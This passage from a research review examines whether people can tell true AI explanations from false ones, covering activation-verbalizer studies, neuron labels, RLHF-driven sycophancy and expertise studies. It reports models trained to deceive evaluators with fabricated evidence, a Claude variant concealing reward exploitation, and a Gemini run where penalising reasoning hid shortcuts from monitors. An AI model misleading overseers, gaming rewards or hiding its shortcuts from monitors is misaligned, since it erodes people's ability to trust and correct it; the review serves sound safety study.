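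Their main objection is that reconstruction doesn't test whether everything in a description is true. Suppose a description says that a state is triggered by apologetic words such as "sorry" and that its purpose is to break bad news gently. The triggers alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, deleting the stated purpose wouldn't lower the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructor's estimate of the activation. The score measures whether a text identifies the right activation, so a description can score well and still be false, much as the flattering rules in the bail study had high fidelity but were false.

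Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth matters to the score. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the pattern was too noisy to settle individual cases. Šekrst and Geld reply that a score that rewarded only closeness to the text would produce the same pattern, since true claims about a text tend to be the closest to it. Removing false claims on the right topic also worsened reconstruction more than removing false claims on an unrelated topic, as expected if the score rewards closeness. Every deleted claim was about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing. The reply seems to me only partly right, because it explains the pattern without showing that truth plays no role.

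 The flat rate of false claims does count in its favor, because a score that punished falsehood should have reduced them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions, for instance changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activations. Claude's rhyme changed to match about half the time. This is good evidence that the word stood for something Claude used, but it comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

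Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it accurately, using the reconstructor of one publicly released autoencoder as the judge. The reconstructor compared the verbalizer's description of each activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the correct description scored closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed one claim in a description to make it false of the conversation. The original scored closer than the altered version only 60.2 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance. With 35 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 73 percent, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

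The two copies could have developed a private code in which the ordinary meaning of the words hardly mattered, but this explanation is unlikely because Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning, and this did little harm. A bigger worry is that the experiment treated the verbalizer's descriptions as true. Since verbalizers often get details wrong, the experiment may sometimes have compared two false claims, which would pull the result toward 50 percent.

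The reconstructor's estimates were compared with the real activation, but human readers have no such check. They can verify a claim about the conversation by reading the conversation, but that does not help them verify a claim about what the model intended.

### The target's knowledge or the verbalizer's

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so a true description may not have come from the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first released in September 2025, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that predate natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

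Earlier researchers had tested such methods with questions like which currency a country uses, after the target model had processed the country's name. Li and colleagues gave the same questions and the original text to a model with no access to the activations. When this model was Meta's Llama 3, it answered 64 percent of the questions correctly on average, the same as LIT and far above the 38 percent for Patchscopes. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has read anything in the target beyond the text it was given.

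To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods, sports and other attributes, and trained a model on their biographies. They varied which model had learned these facts. The averages below are calculated from the paper's figures for six attributes.

| Which model had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
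| Target and verbalizer | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the verbalizers' faithfulness. The target had not been trained on the invented people, so a faithful description of its activations could not have contained their attributes. The verbalizers still supplied these attributes about as often as when the target had been trained on them too. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, particularly for Patchscopes, which was marked correct if any of its many outputs was right. The rest could only have come from the verbalizer's own training.

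The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret because the activations given to the verbalizers may not have contained the facts in a usable form, even though the target could produce the facts when prompted. In a version of the test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple program trained directly on the activations got only 18 to 38 percent right.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (September 2026) report contrary evidence. They trained three versions of each of four openly available models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then applied the original models' existing natural language autoencoders without further training, so the verbalizers had never learned which version was hiding which word.

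For each original model, all three versions received the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the words. Descriptions of the activations on these prompts named the version's own word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 percent. A verbalizer that only restated the prompt would have produced the same descriptions for all three versions, so the difference must have come from the activations.

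These findings are compatible. Torrielli and colleagues used a different kind of verbalizer, and their secrets were common words that it could already write, whereas Li and colleagues asked for invented attributes that their verbalizers had never seen. A verbalizer may be able to describe only what it already has words for. That would be a serious limit for alignment, where the hard case is a model with concepts that people lack. Also, naming "moon" only identifies something in the activation. The verbalizer could still be wrong about a further claim, such as that the model is trying to hide the word.

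The question of sources also affects an auditing test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The target was a version of Claude that exploited supposed flaws in the program scoring its answers and concealed this. It had learned of the flaws from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents using a natural language autoencoder found the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same deceptive model, so the study was already in its memory and may have come from there rather than from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, because the information is true of the model either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to treat the text as a translation of a particular activation.

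### Labels for single neurons

An older approach describes the model's parts one at a time. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, finds what they have in common and writes a label. These inputs can be misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's top sentences from one collection of text could suggest a clear theme while its top sentences from another collection suggested a different one, so either label would have looked convincing on its own.

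Researchers often check a label by using it to predict when the neuron will be active. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can pass this test by describing something that only tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to, and then fail when the data change.

Some ways of checking neuron labels are weaker still. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested common scoring methods with two sanity checks that drastically changed the record of which inputs contained the concept named in the label. A useful score should have dropped, but many hardly changed. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier human studies asked raters only whether a label matched the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly.

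Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs but is labeled "animals". Raters will approve the label because every top example shows an animal, and they will not see the cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive. If the neuron also responds moderately to fur coats, raters will approve the label "dogs" because they will not see the coats either. Oikarinen and colleagues instead had people judge inputs chosen to represent a neuron's whole range of activations, concentrating on the most informative ones to reduce the cost.

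Neurons may be easier to describe than researchers used to think. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer of an improved image model are easily interpretable. But people decide which neurons are "easily interpretable", and they would also apply that label to a neuron whose top examples were misleading.

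Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, considered each neuron's contribution to the model's output as well as its top examples, then tested whether the chosen neurons were useful for detecting harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than programs trained on labeled examples. Badly wrong neuron labels would probably have led to worse results, so this test supports the labels better than a rater's approval would.

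### Few tests with human readers

Almost no studies have directly tested whether people endorse false descriptions of activations. The ratings of neuron labels come closest, but most of those ratings could not have revealed the errors. In the work on natural language autoencoders, the judges were mainly other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims were true of the input text, a DeepSeek model judged which descriptions were relevant to the hidden words, and Denamganaï used the reconstructor. Two Anthropic researchers read 186 descriptions, but only to decide whether each one mentioned a test, not whether Claude really suspected one.

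Researchers could test this with the models that have secret words. They could take descriptions that name "moon", change the word to "ship" in half of them, and ask people which descriptions they believe. A reader with one description and no other information could hardly do better than chance, so the likelihood ratio of endorsement would be close to 1. If only some of the descriptions had been altered, a reader who saw descriptions of many tokens might do better by looking for words that recur. Nobody knows how many readers would think of this, or how much the fluency of the text would reassure them.

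Publicity may lead people to trust these descriptions too much. Šekrst and Geld complain that Anthropic announced the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and that news outlets repeated the idea, although the claims in the technical paper are much more careful. They fear that a regulator would treat a description as testimony and conclude that a model is innocent if a description is missing.

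Christiano and colleagues warned in 2021 that a translator can "make up" the structure its evaluators are looking for. In the vault example, people might accept a translation of the predictor only if it contained a diamond whose location changed sensibly over time. A capable translator could work out such a location from the camera footage and present it as something found in the predictor. Reconstruction offers some protection, because it is usually hard to reconstruct an activation from an invented description. But it protects only the parts of the text that the reconstructor needs, which may not include the claims that matter most to an overseer.

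Anthropic has a growing need for tools that put a model's activations into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less of it to monitor. Such tools already underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to serve as a main line of defense.

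## Explanations produced or trained to win approval

In most of the experiments described so far, readers saw whatever explanation a system happened to produce. But developers train commercial chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favors explanations that people like. A false explanation chosen for its appeal will win approval more often than one chosen at random.

Suppose a model defends a wrong answer, and a defense picked at random has a 30 percent chance of convincing the reader. If the model writes ten defenses and a program that perfectly predicts the reader's taste shows only the best one, the reader is convinced whenever at least one of the ten is convincing, which happens 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent, of the time. The reader is no more gullible than before, but no longer sees the clumsy defenses that would have revealed the error. Approval of right answers can't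 rise above 100 percent, so the likelihood ratio of endorsement moves toward 1.

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training makes the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealized version of RLHF, training reweights the answers that the model could already give:

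new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting the mistake. Agreement rises to about 40 percent with β = 1 and to 65 percent with β = 2. If correcting the mistake earns the extra point instead, β = 1 cuts agreement from 20 to 8 percent. Training therefore amplifies whatever is overrepresented among highly rated answers, whether true or false.

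### Wrong answers before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects human judgments by comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model had produced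 an answer before or after training.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

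| Training signal | Change in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena rewards, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites the experiment as an example of a misleading reward. In the first row of the table, evaluators made more mistakes after training than they would have by guessing at random.

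The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The evaluators had not become lazier either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). In each of the three versions, at least 71 percent of the evaluators made more mistakes after training, so the rise was not due to a few unusually gullible people.

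On the reading questions, the model argued more consistently after training. Before, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model was also better at inventing evidence. In one argument about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with what looked like a long quotation full of economic statistics. An evaluator cited these statistics as a reason to agree, but Wen and colleagues describe them as fabricated.

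Three minutes is far too little time to read a passage of several thousand words, so most evaluators must have skimmed it or searched for key phrases. With more time, they might have caught many of the invented quotations. The programming result also depends partly on the researchers' choice to base the reward on simple tests rather than directly on people's judgments. That choice was reasonable, because the reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators.

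### Evidence from newer models

The experiment used Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. A current model would answer many more of these questions correctly, but people might find its remaining mistakes either more or less convincing. Repeating the experiment with a current model could test this.

Some later work has tested reward models instead of people. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief to each, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. On those questions, when the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring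 one, the kept answer endorsed the mistake more often as the number of candidates grew. No people judged these answers, so the experiment shows a pressure toward agreement but not whether the answers deceive anyone.

The pressure to win approval seems to come from human ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. That fault was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice. The mistakes in the experiment by Wen and colleagues are more worrying because developers who spot-checked the answers might have been fooled too.

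Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could perhaps use it to track how persuasive a model's false explanations become during training.

### Explanations written to deceive

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much deliberately false explanations changed people's minds. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, nobody told the model to mislead people.

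They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 true and false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. About half saw only the verdict, such as "This is true", while the others also saw an explanation. The verdicts were wrong about half the time, and participants learned only afterward that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

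GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". For each headline, the researchers generated five honest and five deceptive explanations and kept the ones that stayed closest to the headline with the least repetition. They then discarded some after checking them by hand. So these explanations were also selected, but for quality rather than measured persuasiveness.

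Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, both statistically significant effects. Because the comparison group saw the same kind of wrong verdict, this is good evidence that the explanations themselves contributed to the change in belief.

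Danry and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings were usually on the right side of the scale, deceptive explanations would produce larger changes even if both kinds were equally persuasive. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison either.

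Some of the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be true if the explanation were. One invalid explanation supported a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand by pointing out that Newsmax had backed Donald Trump, which could be true without any plan to expand. On false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations led to belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. Validity made no significant difference on true headlines.

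This suggests that readers sometimes notice when a reason doesn't support a conclusion. The evidence is limited because the study used only 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each. Valid and invalid explanations therefore belonged to different headlines, which may have differed in other ways. Noticing invalid arguments also doesn't protect readers from valid arguments with false premises. Training for approval could teach a model to write more arguments of this kind, much as the arguments in the experiment by Wen and colleagues became more consistent without becoming more accurate.

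An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), included a second group of participants who judged trivia. Its sample item labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so both labels are wrong. The error may be only in the illustration, and the main results don't depend on those labels, but it shows that researchers' own labels can contain errors.

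### A penalty on what a model writes

Selection can also work by penalizing what evaluators dislike. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google mistakenly applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning during training. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

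Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

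Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but an overseer who only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google measured what the model wrote and did, not whether anyone believed it, so the result is not direct evidence about human endorsement. But it shows that training a model's account of its behavior can make the account look better while the behavior gets worse.

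### When approval rewards accuracy

A defender of approval training can reply that people often recognize errors, so a model trained on their ratings will learn to avoid them. Shapira and colleagues' results partly support this. On the 60 to 70 percent of questions where corrections earned higher rewards, keeping the highest-scoring answer made the model endorse fewer mistakes. But these were factual questions whose answers people can look up, and on the rest, the mistake still earned the higher reward.

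Raters who share a user's misconception tend to prefer answers that agree with it, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when users rate answers to their own questions than when other people rate them. They have not tested this conjecture.

Errors that nearly everyone recognizes can have a large influence on the reward, because in the standard method the reward reflects the average log odds of people's preferences. Suppose people compare ten pairs of answers, each with one that endorses a mistake and one that corrects it. In nine pairs, 55 percent of people prefer the endorsement. In the tenth, where the error is obvious, 99 percent prefer the correction. The nine mild preferences add up to 9 × ln(55/45), or about 1.8, in favor of endorsement. The tenth contributes ln(99/1), or about 4.6, in favor of correction. The average reward is therefore higher for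 correction, even though most people preferred the endorsement in nine of the ten pairs.

The average is a good guide only when selection is gentle. Under strong selection, a few extremely persuasive falsehoods can matter more. Suppose half of a model's possible explanations are true, and evaluators prefer them to nearly all the false ones. One explanation in every 100, however, is false and so persuasive that it beats everything else. If the model writes several explanations and shows only the highest-rated one, the chance that it is false changes as follows:

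| Explanations written | Chance that the chosen one is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |

In this example with invented numbers, selecting for approval among up to ten candidates makes the explanations much more accurate. With 100 candidates, however, there is usually at least one false explanation so appealing that it gets selected. A developer who tested only small numbers of candidates would see the improvement and miss the reversal. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the effect of training in this way.

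Checking an answer also helps only if the check can detect the error. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programming evaluators could run the code, which is a much better check than reading an argument. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some incorrect programs passed all of an evaluator's tests, usually three to five, but failed the fuller set that came with the problem. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied even more on the simple tests that the model had been rewarded for passing.

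When Wen and colleagues used the same training method but rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. But this reward requires someone to know the right answers, and in the vault example people can know them only in simple situations. In other situations, a reporter trained on approval would learn to say what looks right to its evaluators, as a human simulator does.

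## Whether expertise, training and warnings help

If a model learns to write whatever its evaluators find convincing, one remedy is to use evaluators who are harder to fool. Most participants in the experiments described so far had no special preparation, whereas Christiano and colleagues imagined people who had studied the predictor.

"Training" someone to judge an AI system can mean teaching them about:

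- the subject, as when a doctor checks an AI's diagnosis;
- AI in general, including how models are built and how they fail;
- one system's errors, through practice with feedback on when it was wrong;
- the model's own concepts, well enough to tell a true account of them from a false one.

Most experiments have looked at knowledge of the subject or of AI in general, but only training in the model's own concepts would produce the people Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

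If people accept less wrong advice after training, they may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may just be rejecting more advice overall. As with explanations, judging the effect of training therefore takes more than the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

### Clinicians and tutors

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians advice from AI models, some of which they had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing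 which parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent. Reasonably accurate models raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heatmaps. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heatmaps. The benefit of heatmaps with biased models could be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have offset less than two-thirds of the 11.3-point loss.

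Some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have revealed the bias. Clinicians could presumably tell that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they also had to realize that highlighting it was a sign of a fault in the model. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67 percent did not know AI models could be systematically biased. Medical knowledge was not enough, but the study cannot show whether it helped, because there was no comparison group without medical training.

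Differences in experience among doctors may not matter much either. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions influenced their choices, but clinical experience did not correlate with the decisions they made with AI support. How useful the doctors said the explanations were also did not match how much the explanations influenced them. These results do not show whether the AI led the doctors to choose better doses.

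Specialists can still benefit from an AI's answers. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further increase was not statistically significant. These averages do not show what happened when the AI was wrong.

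Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared how 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The study defined effective praise as recognizing something specific that the student did and crediting effort more than ability. Each person judged 20 cases without AI advice and 80 with advice from GPT-4, some of them with explanations. The researchers chose cases so that the advice was right 80 percent of the time, and they reported separate figures for right and wrong advice.

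The paper reports that tutors followed wrong advice 66.0 percent of the time and other participants 74.4 percent. But these averages include the cases where participants saw no advice and happened to make the same mistake as the AI. The table separates cases with and without advice, using averages calculated from the paper's figures. The last column gives the odds of agreeing with the AI when it was right divided by the odds of agreeing when it was wrong.

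| Who judged | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Likelihood ratio | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, without seeing advice | 74.9% | 51.6% | 1.45 | 2.8 |
| Others, without seeing advice | 77.7% | 53.6% | 1.45 | 3.0 |
| Tutors, after seeing advice | 81.9% | 69.6% | 1.18 | 2.0 |
| Others, after seeing advice | 89.2% | 79.6% | 1.12 | 2.1 |

Tutors accepted less of the AI's advice than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. The tutors did slightly better by likelihood ratio and the others slightly better by odds ratio, so the tutors were stricter but not clearly better at telling right advice from wrong. Being stricter made them less accurate, because the AI was usually right.

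Being a tutor also did not protect participants from persuasive text. Written reasons raised tutors' acceptance of wrong advice by about 8 points and of right advice by about 5, compared with about 4 and 2 points for other participants.

However, the study is a weak test of expertise. Without AI, tutors were no more accurate than the other participants, perhaps because everyone had first completed a short course on effective praise. The tutors were also younger, at 22 on average compared with 39, and the researchers had recruited them differently.

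### People who know about AI

The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may not have known enough about AI to interpret a heatmap, but data scientists should. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience about a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw charts from one of two widely used tools, which showed how much features such as age and education contributed to the model's predictions.

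For 97 of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. These participants were about as confident as those who saw the real charts that the explanations were reasonable, but less confident that the model itself was reasonable. They seem to have noticed something odd and blamed the model instead of the chart. The two groups' ratings of whether the model was ready to deploy did not differ significantly, and about two-thirds of participants across both groups leaned toward deployment.

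All participants had access to a tutorial, but most did not understand the charts well. For each of the three chart types, at most 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the scores on the axis meant.

People with more machine-learning experience reported less confidence in the explanations and in the model. The correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27, although Kaur, Nori and colleagues call them strong. Experience therefore accounted for about 3 and 7 percent of the variation. The analysis also combined people who saw real charts with people who saw scrambled ones, so it can't show whether experience helped people recognize false explanations or just led them to give lower ratings in general.

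A low rating for the model was justified in either case, because the researchers had planted faults in its data. For instance, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38. In separate sessions with 11 data scientists, only four noticed a problem with age. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Interpretability tools may even leave practitioners worse informed. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model and its data. Those without interpretability tools answered 59.2 percent correctly, compared with 40.9 to 44.2 percent in the four groups with tools. The group without tools also spent longer, about 20 minutes on average compared with three to five. In an exploratory analysis, previous experience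 did not predict who settled for a plausible answer.

The questions may make the harm look larger than it is. The researchers wrote some of the wrong options to look right to anyone glancing at the charts, and on at least one question, people without the tools saw the chart only if they asked for a hint. The gap might be smaller on questions without such misleading options.

Experts may approach these tools differently from novices. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and concluded that curiosity drives novices, while efficiency and caution drive experts. Caution would explain the lower ratings in the 2020 survey, but cautious people may still be unable to tell a false explanation from a true one.

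A study of the general public produced a larger contrast. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. The table covers cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, and its ratios are calculated from the paper's percentages.

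| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanations, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 1.05 |
| Text explanations, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 1.38 |
| Bar charts, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | 0.90 |
| All participants without AI experience | 51.0% | 40.2% | 1.27 |
| All participants with AI experience | 47.1% | 32.3% | 1.46 |

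Among people who read text explanations, those without AI experience switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones. Those with experience switched less often to either, especially to wrong ones, which suggests that they were more discerning as well as harder to persuade. But bar charts with the same kind of information about which features mattered led experienced people to switch to wrong answers more often than to right ones, which is evidence against this interpretation. Spillner and colleagues do not report how often bar charts misled people without experience.

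These percentages may rest on very few cases. Seventy-four people saw text and 63 saw bar charts, but the paper does not report how many in each group had AI experience. The "wrong" column includes only cases where the participant started with the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one. A rate of 73.3 percent could come from as few as 15 cases, with 11 switches, which would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 45 to 92 percent.

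Spillner and colleagues found that text explanations had a significantly smaller effect on switching among people with AI experience. That analysis combined right and wrong advice, so it is evidence only that these people were stricter. The study did not test whether AI experience made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

ChatGPT had written the text explanations from numbers showing how much each feature affected the prediction, and it added reasons of its own. In one explanation, it wrote that unemployment was 8.9 percent when a student enrolled and suggested that a stable economy might have helped the student find part-time work. The numbers showed that the unemployment rate had affected the prediction, but not why.

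Many participants probably never read that far. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to check whether people were paying attention, and 87 percent of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read closely. But the mere presence of a long explanation may be part of what persuades people, even if they don't read it closely.

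### Thinking before accepting advice

If people don't read an AI's explanations carefully, changing how they receive its advice may help more than teaching them about AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted advice. Depending on the design, participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it. The study compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

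The analysis included 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavor. The simulated AI gave a correct suggestion 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient other than the main source of carbohydrates. The table shows how well participants identified the main source.

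| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points, a statistically significant drop. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so people must have lost some of the benefit of right advice. The size of that loss can be estimated. If *x* is the share of right advice that people followed when they saw it immediately, then:

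0.75*x* + 0.25 × 8% = 56%

This gives an *x* of about 72 percent, compared with about 67 percent for people made to think first. Acceptance therefore fell by about 5 points for right advice and 16 for wrong advice, and the likelihood ratio rose from about 1.1 to 1.4. The odds of following right advice rose from 1.4 to 2.2 times the odds of following wrong advice.

This suggests that thinking first helped people tell good advice from bad, and did not just make them accept less advice overall. The estimate is rough because the published averages include statistical adjustments, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test this comparison. The benefit was also incomplete. When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first chose the right ingredient only 27 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people with no AI. On the full task, which included choosing a substitute, acceptance of wrong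 advice fell from 30 to 26 percent, but this drop could have been due to chance.

The paper concludes, from correlations between ratings and performance, that people did best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, participants rated their wish to use the thinking-first designs at 3.62 out of 5 and the simpler ones at 3.78, but the difference was not significant. They did find the thinking-first designs significantly more complex.

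People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more than others, but the results don't establish a difference between the groups. Their acceptance of wrong advice fell from 77 to 57 percent, while the others' fell from 50 to 37 percent. Only the first drop was significant, which doesn't show that the two drops differed from each other. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Their success rates rose from 8 to 29 percent among those who enjoy such work and from 9 to 26 percent among the others.

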